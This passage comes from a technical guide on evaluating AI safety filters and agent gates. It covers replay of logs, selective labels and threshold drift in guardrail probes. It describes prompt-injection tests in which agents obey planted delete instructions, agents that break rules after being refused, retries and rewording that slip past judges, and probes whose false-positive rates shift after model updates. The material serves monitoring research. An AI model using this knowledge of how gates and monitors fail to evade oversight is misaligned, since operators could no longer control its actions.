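With inverse-probability weighting, each harmful item from the first group counts as 20 because it had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, and each from the second counts as 80. The estimated total is the sum of *y*/*π* over the reviewed items, where *y* is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, and *π* is the item's probability of selection. On average, an item with a 1 in 20 chance appears in one sample out of twenty and counts as 20 when it does, so it counts once overall. Without the weights, the operator would estimate 1,250 harmful items from the 25 found among the 200 reviewed.

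The same reviews show that the higher threshold would release about 160 harmful items and 1,840 harmless ones. The interval for the harmful items is still wide, about 50 to 270, but the operator has 100 labels directly relevant to the decision instead of 40.

The method works only if every item has some chance of selection. If a filter sends everything above a threshold to review and nothing below it, weighting can't make up for the missing items. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this situation, where the score alone determines which outcomes the decision-maker sees. It calls learning only from the accepted cases a naive solution.

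If nobody set the selection probabilities in advance, an operator can sometimes estimate them from the log. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) does this with inverse-probability weighting. This requires assuming that, apart from chance, selection depends only on recorded facts. Moderators who open whichever messages catch their eye would violate this assumption, since the log doesn't record what drew their attention.

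### Daily estimates at Pinterest

Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to measure what users see. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define prevalence as the share of all views that went to content violating a given policy. They choose posts with a probability proportional to

views^*ν* × (score^*γ* + *ε*),

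where the score comes from the company's existing safety models. The exponents *ν* and *γ* control how much the views and the score matter, and the small constant *ε* keeps a post with a very low score from dropping out entirely. A language model then labels the chosen posts according to the written policy, and the calculation weights each label by the inverse of the post's probability.

In three policy areas, samples chosen using the scores had about 6 to 11 times the share of violating posts found in samples chosen by views alone. More violations in the sample usually mean a narrower interval for the same number of labels. The scores only affect which posts get labeled, so a worse scoring model should make the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Pinterest updates that model, it calculates prevalence with both the old and new scores and checks that the results agree within sampling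 error.

Measuring rare violations still requires many labels. Typical settings use 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day in each policy area, which is enough to detect a relative change of about 5% to 6.5% between weeks. Dobi and colleagues treat their formula for these limits as a best case because it assumes that errors on different days are independent. In many areas, ambiguous cases, labelling quality and changes in what people post cause more of the daily variation than sampling does.

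Pinterest samples only from posts that somebody viewed, so its prevalence figures can measure how much harm got past the filter, but not whether the posts it blocked were harmful. An operator who wants to know both needs a separate sample of blocked items, like the 200 above.

### Releasing items to measure outcomes

When the label is an outcome, the operator can get it for a blocked item only by letting the item through. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk on fraud detection at Stripe, Manapat recommends adding randomness to the live system to get these labels. For example, a filter could let through a random 5% of the payments it would normally block. Each would represent 20 such payments, and later disputes would show how many of the blocks were justified. The payments let through could also serve as unbiased training data for the next model.

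Releasing some blocked items is reasonable for small payments, because the company can refund the victim of a fraud. It isn't reasonable for death threats, instructions for making weapons, or an AI agent's command to delete a customer's database, because nobody can undo the harm. In those cases, the operator should have people review blocked items without releasing them. A reviewer can usually tell whether a message was a threat or whether an agent had permission for a command, though not what would have happened next. This review also has a drawback, since somebody has to read the material.

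An operator can also limit releases to the least dangerous items. For example, the filter might release one in twenty payments that score just above the block threshold, and none with very high scores or large amounts. The estimate then applies only to the kinds of payment that had a chance of release.

Outcomes can mislead an operator even when they are available, because the filter may have changed them. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. If researchers later fit a new score to all the patients' records, women at high risk will look safer than they are, because many of them took aspirin. Doctors who rely on the new score may then not give aspirin to similar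 women.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random group of patients whose treatment doesn't depend on the score. Doctors treat these patients according to ordinary good practice, and researchers fit the next version of the score to the patients' records. Using patients who had a score but received no treatment isn't enough, because the score helped determine who went untreated.

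Patients in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding it can still be the ethical choice, because an outdated or biased score would harm patients in the whole population. Under their assumptions, the total cost for *N* patients grows no faster than *N*^(2/3). With eight times as many patients, the limit on the total cost is four times as high, so the limit per patient halves.

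The argument is weaker for a safety filter. Patients in the holdout set still see a doctor, but users in a filter's holdout set might have no protection unless human moderators took over. An operator also doesn't need a holdout set to find out whether a message broke the rules, because blocking a message doesn't change what it says. Blocking may, however, change what the sender writes next.

### When the labels are wrong

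Reviewers' mistakes can favour the current filter, particularly if they see its score before they decide. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom saw a language model's suggested labels. Those who saw the suggestions didn't work faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted them. When the researchers used the resulting labels to evaluate the model, its F1 was much higher than with labels from people who had worked without suggestions.

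*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of annotation in several languages, avoids this by showing the model's output only after the annotators have made their own judgments. The comparison is still useful then, because in several cases the model had found something the annotators had overlooked. For a changed set, the operator should hide the score and both policies' decisions from reviewers. Mixing in some unchanged items also helps, so that reviewers don't assume every message is borderline.

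Labels can also be out of date. A moderator may have labelled "I know where you park" harmless in March, before the operator extended its written policy to cover veiled threats. If the operator uses that label in April, a threshold that catches the message will appear to have raised a false alarm. Meta's system gives older labels less weight, partly because the company's standards change, but this only reduces the effect of an incorrect label. Pinterest records the policy version behind each label and periodically relabels older items. An operator with a small changed set can have people relabel all of it.

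A language model makes labelling much cheaper, but the model that judged the content shouldn't label its own decisions. Whatever caused its errors the first time will probably cause them again, so many of them will look like correct decisions. Pinterest uses a labelling model that is separate from the models that enforce its policies. On test items labelled by policy specialists, the labelling model's F1 was within about 0.5% of human reviewers' F1. People also check a random sample of its labels after launch. A separate model can still repeat the first model's errors, since both may misinterpret the same slang.

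If the operator knows how often the labelling model errs, a standard formula can correct the total. Dobi and colleagues give it as

true share = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*),

where *r* is the share of harmful items that the labelling model recognises and *f* is the share of harmless items that it wrongly calls harmful. Suppose it labels the 120 changed messages with *r* = 90% and *f* = 10%. It will label about 11 of the 12 harmful messages as harmful, but also about 11 of the 108 harmless ones. The measured share is 18%, and the formula gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 10%, which is the correct 12 messages.

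The operator has to measure *r* and *f* on items similar to those in the changed set, which often consists of borderline cases. A test set of obvious cases might give *r* = 98% and *f* = 2%, and the formula would then estimate 20 harmful messages instead of 12. The safest way to measure the two rates is to have people label a random sample of the changed set. Pinterest usually leaves its published figures uncorrected and monitors *r* and *f* over time.

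### Bounds without labels

If the operator can't get any labels, they can still use the replay to bound how good or bad a change could be. For the candidate that would release 2,000 blocked items, with one miss again counted as ten false alarms, the weighted error falls by 2,000 if all the items are harmless and rises by 20,000 if all are harmful. That range is 22,000 wide. In general, the width is (1 + *c*) × *m*, where *c* is the weight of a miss and *m* is the number of released items. D’Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that has the same form. The uncertainty comes entirely from cases that the current system rejects and the candidate would accept.

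The operator can also work out what share of the released items would have to be harmful to make the change a bad one. The change is an improvement if fewer than 1 in 1 + *c* are harmful, which here is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Someone who knows the traffic well may be confident that the true share is far above or below that. The sample of 100 gave an estimate of 8%, with an interval from about 3% to 13%, so even those labels wouldn't show whether this change is an improvement.

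Outcomes from another live policy can narrow the bounds. If a random part of the traffic has already run under a more lenient policy, some items like the 2,000 will have gone through and produced outcomes. D'Amour notes that combining outcomes from two live systems gives tighter bounds than using outcomes from the more lenient one alone.

Sometimes a change is justified even under the worst assumption about the missing labels. Liu and colleagues prove that some existing decision rules have an alternative that is more accurate for both of two groups of people and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. For a simpler example, suppose a candidate fraud-screening policy would release 30 payments that the current policy blocked and would block 50 accepted payments that later proved fraudulent. Even if all 30 released payments were fraudulent, the candidate would let through 20 fewer fraudulent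 payments than the current policy.

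## What if the new policy changes what people or agents do next?

A replay uses events recorded under the current policy, but people and AI agents respond to a filter's decisions. If the candidate policy had been live, some of those events might not have happened, and others might have happened instead.

### When the recorded events can stay fixed

Holding the events fixed is harmless when the decision on one item does not affect which items come later. Emails to a company from thousands of unrelated strangers come close to this, since most senders never learn what the filter did. If the filter delivers messages while they wait for review, the operator can also move some of them from review to allow without the senders noticing.

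In a conversation, blocking one message can change what the player sends next. Suppose the filter blocks "I know where you park" and then "i know where u p4rk", but lets through a vaguer third version. If the operator replays a more lenient policy that allows all three, delivered threats appear to rise from one to three. But under that policy the first message would have arrived, so the player would have had little reason to send the other two.

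With a stricter candidate, the error goes the other way. Suppose a lower threshold would block another 200 harmful messages. If half the senders reword their messages and 60 of those 100 new versions get through, the change prevents 140 harmful messages instead of 200. The operator can't get these rates from the log, because the current filter never blocked those 200 messages. The closest evidence is how often users tried again after the current filter blocked a message.

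Repeated attempts can make even a good judge much less effective. If the judge misses each violation independently with probability *β*, the chance that at least one of *H* attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − *β*)^*H*, a formula that Ray gives for AI agents that attempt a violation at every step. A 20% miss rate gives three attempts a 49% chance. Real attempts are rarely independent, though, because the same text will usually get the same score again, and a sender who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts.

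Adversaries may also adapt to a threshold before the operator changes it. Suppose spammers edit their messages until they score below a threshold of 0.90, and the log contains 500 of these messages with scores between 0.80 and 0.90. A replay at 0.80 catches all 500, but the spammers can start editing again as soon as their messages stop arriving. An unusual cluster of scores just below the current threshold is a sign that spammers may adapt to the new one too.

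### Logs with random decisions

Recommender systems also have selective labels, because a news site records clicks only on the articles it shows. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, test new recommendation algorithms on old logs with a method that they also call replay:

1. For a while, the site shows each visitor one of *K* articles at random and records any clicks.
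2. The candidate algorithm goes through the log and picks an article for each visitor.
3. If the pick matches the article that the visitor saw, the event counts. Otherwise the program discards it, and the candidate learns nothing from it.
4. The share of clicks among the remaining events is the estimate of the candidate's click rate.

Every event has the same 1 in *K* chance of a match, so the matching events are a fair sample of all visits. With 20 articles, a million visits leave about 50,000 usable events. Li and colleagues prove that the method works even for an algorithm that learns from earlier clicks, and they found that its estimates closely matched live tests on Yahoo's front page. The random choice doesn't have to be uniform, but a non-uniform choice wastes more data.

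Filter logs usually lack this randomness. If a filter blocks every message that scores 0.95, a candidate that allows such messages will never match the log on those messages. Keeping only the matches would discard every item on which the two policies disagree. To create the randomness, the operator would sometimes have to allow items that the filter should block, which carries the same risks as releasing them to collect outcome labels.

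The method also assumes that events are independent, so it can't account for a user rewording a blocked message unless the operator treats the whole conversation as one event. The candidate policy then has to match every recorded decision in the conversation. If the original filter chose between two actions with equal probability at each of 15 steps, a candidate would match only about one conversation in 32,768 (2¹⁵).

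### One request under four policies

An operator can replay a single request from an AI agent as safely as a single message. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) uses this method to test permissions for agents that read malicious instructions. In one example, a user asks for a summary of a report, but the retrieved text contains an instruction to delete the file. The program records the agent's next request, then submits it unchanged under four policies, restoring the files to the same state before each test. One policy accepts a broad credential that permits any action. The other three permit only the actions and resources that the task needs, and differ in how they check the request.

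Across 128 hand-written scenarios, five small language models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks after reading the malicious text. The broad credential let 1,649 of them run, and the three narrower policies let none run. Correctly enforced permissions should produce those zeros, so the more informative result is that the other 405 requests failed for some other reason even with the broad credential. Counting every denial as prevented harm would overstate the benefit by about a quarter. A changed set can lead to the same mistake if it includes actions that would have failed anyway.

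After a denial, each model got one more decision. Hagverdiyev reports these decisions separately from the paired comparison, because the model had seen a denial that it wouldn't have seen with the broad credential. Depending on the model and the policy, in 54% to 100% of these decisions the model either took a permitted action that succeeded or used no tool. Neither outcome means that it completed its task. None of these decisions caused harm, but the narrow permissions were still in force and each model had only one more decision.

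### Blocking changes the rest of the episode

An agent's task may take dozens of steps, and a block at one step can change all the later ones. Ray illustrates this with two systems that behave identically when nothing blocks them. After a block at the first step, one ends safely and the other attempts a new violation. Records of unblocked runs look the same for both systems, and so do the judge's error rates. Ray uses this example to prove that no method limited to such records can always determine how much intervention is needed to prevent every violation.

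Ray also ran an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without a gate, a decision policy that acts on each tool call before it runs. With a strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With a milder gate, 29 succeeded only when it was off and 22 only when it was on. The milder gate therefore changed the outcome on 51 tasks but reduced successful attacks by only seven. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate on to the agent's response to being blocked. If the agent's output also varies by chance, some of the 22 would have succeeded in another run without the gate, and repeating those runs would show how many.

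In a larger test of 949 episodes, the strict gate cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it also blocked 78% of calls and reduced the share of completed tasks from 25% to 18%.

When agents retry, a fixed threshold may also be the wrong kind of policy. Ray calculated the best policies for a small two-step mathematical model that allowed at most 5% of episodes to be unsafe. The best fixed threshold had a cost of 1.137. A policy that could use everything from the earlier step had a cost of 0.551, but an operator who replays only fixed thresholds would never find it.

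An operator who adds another judge still needs to observe how the agent responds to the additional blocks, even if the judges' combined error rates can be calculated from the log. Ray considers a gate that blocks an action if any of several judges flags it, and gives bounds on its error rates at a single step. Suppose two judges have false-positive rates of 2% and 3% and miss rates of 20% and 30%. Together they flag between 3% and 5% of harmless actions and miss between 0% and 20% of harmful ones, depending on how much their errors overlap. If the log holds both judges' scores and the correct labels for the same actions, the operator can count the overlap and doesn't need the bounds.

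### Following an episode to its first deviation

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies which parts of an agent's log remain valid under a new gate. Its method follows each recorded episode, one run of the agent on a task, until the first step where the old and new gates would act differently. The paper calls this step the first deviation.

Their example is an episode with four steps, which the judge scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The current gate let every call run. A new gate that stops the episode at any score above 0.94 would first deviate at the third step. Up to that point, the log shows what would have happened under the new gate. In general, an episode falls into one of three cases:

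- Agree: the two gates act the same way at every step, so the recorded outcome still holds.
- Stop: the new gate ends the episode at the first deviation. The log covers everything before the stop, and the operator has to state how to count what comes after it.
- Continue: the new gate does something different, such as refusing the call, and the agent carries on. The log doesn't show what the agent would do next.

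The new gate's harm rate is the number of harmful episodes across the three cases divided by the total number of episodes. A replay gives the counts for the first two cases, but the count for the third requires other evidence.

This calculation assumes that nothing else changes, including the model, the tools, the users and the server settings. It also assumes that the agent doesn't behave differently in advance because it knows about the gate, though it may react once the gate blocks something.

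The operator's rule for stopped episodes is also an assumption. Zhao and colleagues count a stopped episode as a failed task and include only the harm that happened before the stop. This may be too optimistic if a user starts the task again. In one log of 1,000 episodes, the gate would have stopped 372 before any harm, and the replayed harm rate was 3.9%. If a share *p* of those 372 led to harm later, the rate would be 3.9% + 37.2% × *p*, which is below 10% only if *p* is less than about 16%.

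Zhao and colleagues tested the replay against live runs. Their agent carried out command-line tasks in a sandbox, an environment where mistakes have no outside effects. They counted any action that broke one of four rules, such as the ban on network access, as harm. The replay predicted a harm rate of 3.9% for the stopping gate, and the rate in 1,000 live runs was 3.0%.

Predictions for a stronger agent and for an airline booking assistant were also within 3 percentage points of the live results, the planned margin. That margin was wide for the airline assistant, since the gate lowered harm by only about 5 points, but its replay and live results differed by just 0.1 points.

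### Why a permissive log can test a stricter policy

A stricter stopping gate only shortens recorded episodes. If the old gate let all four steps of the example run, the operator can cut the episode after the second step and see what remains. But if the old gate had stopped the episode at the third step, the log would have no fourth step. A candidate with a threshold of 0.98 would let the third call run, and the operator couldn't tell from the log what that call would have done or what the agent would have proposed next.

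For single messages, a log that includes the blocked ones is enough to replay a more lenient policy's decisions. But if the new policy would allow an action that was blocked in an agent's episode, the log doesn't contain what the agent would have done next. The new policy would have to judge those actions too, so even the number it would block is unknown.

Zhao and colleagues therefore advise operators to collect their logs under the most permissive gate that is safe. In a sandbox, that gate can allow everything. On a live service, operators must accept more risk to get a more useful log, and for dangerous actions the most permissive safe gate may already be strict.

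A permissive log is not enough if the stricter gate lets the agent retry after a refusal. The gate never refused anything in that log, so the log has no record of how the agent responds to a refusal.

### When did the harm happen?

To replay a stop, the operator needs to know whether and when harm occurred. In the four-step example, the stop would prevent harm at the fourth step but not at the second, which comes before it. If the log records only "harm occurred" for the whole episode, the operator can't tell these two cases apart.

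Zhao and colleagues used 300 episodes to measure how knowing the time of each harm affects the harm ceiling, which is the highest harm rate compatible with the log at 95% confidence. With the times, they counted 12 harmful episodes under the stopping gate and certified a ceiling of 6.4%. Without the times, they had to assume that the gate prevented none of the recorded harm, so they counted 37 harmful episodes and the ceiling rose to 15.9%.

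Collecting more episodes doesn't solve the problem. In the log of 1,000 episodes, the ceiling was 5.1% with the timing and 11.1% without it. An operator can sometimes recover the timing by checking the recorded actions again. This worked for all 1,200 airline episodes, because the recorded actions fully determined the state of the booking database at each step.

### Two gates that let the agent retry

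For their largest test, Zhao and colleagues recorded 7,200 episodes in the command-line sandbox with no gate. They considered two gates that refuse a risky call and let the agent try again up to twice. Gate 1 would have blocked at least one call in 14% of the episodes. Gate 2, which had a lower threshold, would have done so in 41%.

From the log alone, Zhao and colleagues could only calculate a range for each gate's harm rate. The lower end is the rate if the agent gives up after its first refusal and causes no further harm. The upper end is the rate if it breaks a rule in every episode where it still has a step left. To narrow the range, they saved copies of the sandbox while recording the log. They then restored the copies saved just before a gate's first block, refused the call, and let the agent continue. They fixed their predictions before looking at the results of these live runs.

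| Method | Harm rate, gate 1 | Harm rate, gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Log, with each retry counted as a stop | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Log, with the blocked calls deleted | 31.1% | 19.0% |
| Log, as if there were no gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Log plus reruns from saved states | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The estimated share of harmful episodes under gate 2 combines three groups. The gate would have blocked nothing in 4,271 episodes, of which 387 were harmful. In another 92, its first block would have come at the last step, when the agent had no chance to retry, and 23 of these were already harmful. Rerunning the other 2,837 produced 730 harmful episodes. In total, 1,140 of 7,200 episodes were harmful, or 15.8%.

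Counting a retry as a stop made the harm rate 4.3 percentage points too low for gate 1 and 6.5 points too low for gate 2. In about one in 15 episodes under gate 2, the agent apparently broke a rule only after a refusal. Deleting the blocked calls and keeping the rest of each episode made the rates 2.3 and 2.5 points too high, respectively. This method assumes that the agent carries on with its original plan after a call is blocked.

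These errors were large enough to reverse the decisions about which gate to approve. Zhao and colleagues would approve a gate only if, with 95% confidence, its harm rate was at most 25% and its task success rate was at least 37%. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. With the reruns, gate 2 passed and gate 1 failed, as they did with the live results. An operator who counted retries as stops and accepted the resulting rates as correct would have approved gate 1, with an estimated harm rate of 24.5%, and rejected gate 2, with an estimated success rate of 33.4%.

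The reruns came within the planned margin of 1.5 points for both gates. However, the live harm rate was 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than predicted in all four of the study's comparisons for retry gates. For the two gates in the table, the 90% intervals for the difference exclude zero, so the restored runs may slightly underestimate the harm rate. The researchers checked that each restored sandbox had the right files, but they didn't verify the rest of its state.

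A small restoration error matters little if the estimated harm rate is far from the limit. If a share *m* of the episodes is open and the harm probability in the reruns is wrong by at most *γ*, the overall harm rate is wrong by at most *m* × *γ*. For gate 2, *m* was about 35%, and the estimate was 9.2 points below the 25% limit. Sampling error aside, the harm probability in the reruns would have to be about 26 points too low before the true rate could exceed the limit.

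With the log already recorded, the reruns needed 15% as many agent calls as the full live tests of both gates. A fairer comparison is with a live test just large enough to reach both decisions at least 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues calculated afterwards that such a test would have needed twice as many calls as the reruns. But if an operator had to record the 7,200 episodes first, that smaller live test would have needed less than half as many calls as the log and the reruns together. Reruns therefore reduce the number of agent calls only if a suitable log already exists or one log is used to test many gates.

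The agents in these tests were all openly available Qwen models, and they worked in only two environments, the command-line sandbox and the airline booking system. None of them was trying to evade the gate. An agent with a harmful goal might respond to a refusal by looking for a less suspicious route, so its harm rate after a block could be much higher.

### Which states to save

Saving the sandbox before every risky-looking step takes a lot of storage. The 7,200 episodes produced 16,456 saved states, which took up 441 gigabytes. Zhao and colleagues show that an operator who only wants to test different thresholds can keep far fewer states.

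A threshold gate first blocks at a step that scores higher than every step before it. In the example with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, the first block can't come at the fourth step, because any threshold low enough to block 0.30 would already have blocked 0.97. The operator therefore doesn't need to save the state at the fourth step. The last permitted step of an episode doesn't need a saved state either, since the agent can't act after it, and the first step needs only a fresh start. For measuring harm, 6,332 of the saved states, totaling 173 gigabytes, would have been enough.

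When episodes are longer, more of them have to be rerun to learn their outcomes, because each additional step gives the new gate another chance to deviate from the log. In a separate log of 600 episodes, a retry gate agreed with the log in 77% of episodes after one step but 57% after 40 steps. The range for its harm rate widened from 1.8–3.0% to 4.3–47.3%. For a stopping gate on the same episodes, the estimated harm rate stayed at 4.3% from the fifteenth step on, apart from a few episodes with unknown outcomes.

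### When the agent or its surroundings change too

Zhao and colleagues tested the second assumption by telling the agent about the gate in its prompt. The gate then stopped 181 of 400 episodes, compared with 153 when the agent didn't know about it. The 95% interval for the increase runs from 2 to 12 percentage points. Replaying logs recorded without the announcement had predicted a stop rate close to the one observed without it. The announcement made the agent propose more calls that the gate rated as risky, although 10 of the 400 episodes were harmful in each condition. Any other change to the prompt might have had a similar effect, so the test doesn't prove that the agent was reacting to the meaning of the announcement. An operator who adds a warning along with a stricter threshold still can't rely on a replay that changes only the threshold.

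Replacing the agent's model is a much larger change. Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the recorded inputs and random seeds from 99 episodes, and it reproduced none of them. The original model reproduced all 99, but only one or two when the researchers changed the numerical precision or the low-level software that ran it. The operator therefore couldn't use the old log to determine how any episode would go with the new model, and would need new runs from the first step. A replay that changes only the gate reads the agent's actions from the log, so the agent doesn't have to reproduce them.

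An agent's behaviour can also depend on what another agent did before it. Zhao and colleagues ran 1,600 relays in which one agent worked on a task and a second agent continued in the same workspace. The second agent broke a rule in 11.5% of the relays. When it was tested on the same tasks in a clean workspace, the rate was 17.8%. When it started from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace, the rate was about 11.8%, close to that of the live relays.

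The two agents also tended to fail on the same tasks. Both broke a rule in 8.5% of the relays, more than four times the 1.9% expected if their failures were independent. An operator who multiplied the two agents' separate harm rates would therefore underestimate how often both fail.

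## Why does a threshold change its meaning when the prompt or model changes?

In the replays described so far, the same judge produced all the scores. But operators change their judges when they reword the written policy, switch to a better model, or replace one that the provider has retired. If they leave the threshold alone, it may then flag different shares of harmless and harmful items, even though the decision policy and the traffic are the same. This change in the threshold's operating point, caused by a change in the judge, is called threshold drift.

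A threshold of 0.60 is a bit like a pass mark of 60 in an exam. If the school sets a harder exam the next year and keeps the same pass mark, some students who would have passed the old exam will fail.

### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

Suppose the scores of harmless messages follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (Not every judge's scores are confined to the range from 0 to 1.) The operator wants a false-positive rate of 1% and sets the threshold at 2.326, because 1% of a standard normal distribution lies above that value. In general, for a threshold *T* and harmless scores with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*,

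false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*)/*σ*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*.

Now the operator installs a new judge that gives harmless messages a mean score of 0.5. The threshold is 1.826 standard deviations above the new mean, so the false-positive rate rises to 3.4%. If the standard deviation also grows to 1.2, the rate becomes 1 − Φ(1.522), or 6.4%.

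To see the effect on detection, suppose the old judge's scores for harmful messages had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new judge changes every score by the same formula.

| Change to every score | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 0.921 |
| Add 0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 0.921 |
| Multiply by 1.2, then add 0.5 | 6.4% | 68% | 0.921 |

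In a log of 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, the number of flags would rise from about 136 to about 702, and precision would fall from 27% to 10%. An operator who compared the judges by AUROC would still conclude that they were equivalent, because both formulas keep the messages in the same order and AUROC stays the same.

Drift in the other direction is harder to notice. If the new judge lowered every score by 0.5, the false-positive rate would fall to 0.2% and the true-positive rate to 20%. The moderators would have a shorter queue and fewer users would complain, even though the filter would miss four out of five harmful messages.

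When scores shift upward, the false-positive rate grows by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. Adding 0.5 to every score multiplies a false-positive rate of 5% by about 2.5, a rate of 1% by 3.4 and a rate of 0.1% by 4.8. This matters because filters on busy services usually need low false-positive rates.

Threshold drift can also distort a replay if the judge changed halfway through the log. Suppose half of the harmless messages were scored by the old judge and half by the new one, whose scores for them have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2. A sweep over the whole log would give a threshold of about 3.0 for a false-positive rate of 1%. But only the new judge is still running, and its false-positive rate at 3.0 is 1.9%. The sweep averaged that rate with the old judge's rate of about 0.1%.

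### Why the average score can hide the change

An operator might compare two judges by checking whether the average score has moved. For scores between 0 and 1, there is an exact relation between the average score and the filter's decisions. A message that scores 0.72 is flagged at every threshold up to 0.72, which is 72% of all possible thresholds. The average score of a log is therefore the share of messages flagged, averaged over all thresholds. If *F*(*t*) is the share that the filter flags at threshold *t* with the old scores, and *F′*(*t*) is the share with the new ones, then

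mean new score − mean old score = ∫₀¹ (*F′*(*t*) − *F*(*t*)) d*t*.

A live filter runs at one or two thresholds, so an average over all of them can be misleading. Suppose that, in a log of 100 messages, a new judge raises ten scores from 0.55 to 0.65 and lowers ten others from 0.35 to 0.25. The average score doesn't change, but a filter that flags messages that score 0.60 or higher now flags ten more, because all the increases crossed the threshold and none of the decreases did.

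The average absolute change in score equals the share of messages whose decision changes, averaged over all thresholds. In the example, the average absolute change is 0.02, so an average of 2% of decisions change across thresholds, but 10% change at 0.60. Conversely, if a new judge raises every harmless message's score from 0.05 to 0.25, the average change is large, but no decision at 0.60 changes.

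The number of items flagged at the filter's own threshold is a better guide. But as with a change of rules, newly flagged items can offset items that are no longer flagged, so the operator has to compare the decisions item by item.

### One threshold through sixteen model updates

Some filters use a probe instead of a prompted judge. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a prompt. Replacing the language model therefore changes the probe's scores, even if the probe itself stays the same.

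Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens to a probe's threshold when the underlying model is updated. They tested 16 updates between publicly available models, such as from one version of Mistral to the next. For each update, they trained probes on the old model to recognise harmful prompts and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then ran the same prompts through the new model without changing the probe or the threshold. They repeated the test for two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests.

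The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between half and double its original value in seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows five of the tests.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to instruct model | 17.4 | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
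| OLMo-2 7B, base model to first fine-tuned model | 5.9 | 71% to 90% | 0.973 to 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42% to 57% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| OLMo-2 7B, first to second fine-tuned model | 1.05 | 83% to 84% | 0.986 to 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

An instruct model is a base model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when Mistral-7B's base model was replaced with its instruct model. (The multiplier of 17.4 is slightly higher than the ratio of these two rates because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the data.) Moving to the next version of the instruct model had the opposite effect, with very few false positives and half the detection rate. AUROC fell slightly in both cases, so it didn't show whether the false-positive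 rate had risen or fallen.

The arithmetic in the first example describes these results fairly well. Shire and Kim used only the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores to predict how much the false-positive rate would change. They fixed this prediction in advance for 63 combinations of an update and a layer of the model, and it came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in about 90% of them. In many of the 63, however, the rate changed little. Among the 22 where it moved substantially, the prediction succeeded in 17, while a version that allowed only for the shift in the mean succeeded in nine, so the spread of the scores matters as well as their average.

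False positives can increase most among harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The XSTest test set includes 250 of these prompts, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. A probe at one of Mistral's middle layers flagged 5% of them on the base model and 48% after the update to the instruct model.

The study gives stronger evidence that the problem exists than of how often it occurs. Eight of the ten large increases came from the first phase, in which Shire and Kim chose the updates without a rule fixed in advance. Most of those updates turned a base model into an instruct model, and the probes read the prompts without the formatting instruct models normally receive. In the second phase, which followed a registered rule, only three of nine updates changed the rate by a factor of two or more. When Shire and Kim repeated that phase with probes that read only the last position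 of each prompt, none of the nine updates doubled the rate. All the models had at most 9 billion parameters.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one Mistral model on three sets of training data. The two sets meant to make the model safer moved the false-positive rate five to seven times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as the general-purpose set did. The drift was largest after only 25 training steps and was no worse after 400. Shire and Kim suggest, as an interpretation, that safety training might make the model's internal response to ordinary prompts look more like its response to harmful ones. An operator can't assume that a threshold will keep its false-positive rate after an update, even if the update is short or meant to improve safety.

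### Detecting drift without new labels

After an update, the operator can usually run old prompts through the new model but has no new labels. Shire and Kim tested a check that needs only the harmless prompts originally used to set the threshold. It computes the mean and standard deviation of their scores before and after the update, puts both pairs into the normal formula, and divides the new estimated false-positive rate by the old one. It raises an alarm if this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example at the beginning, the ratio would be about 6.4.

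They compared this with other checks across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. A combination counted as damaged if its actual false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

| Check | Damaged cases that raised an alarm | Undamaged cases that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by at least 0.05, or to below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
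| Direct count of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

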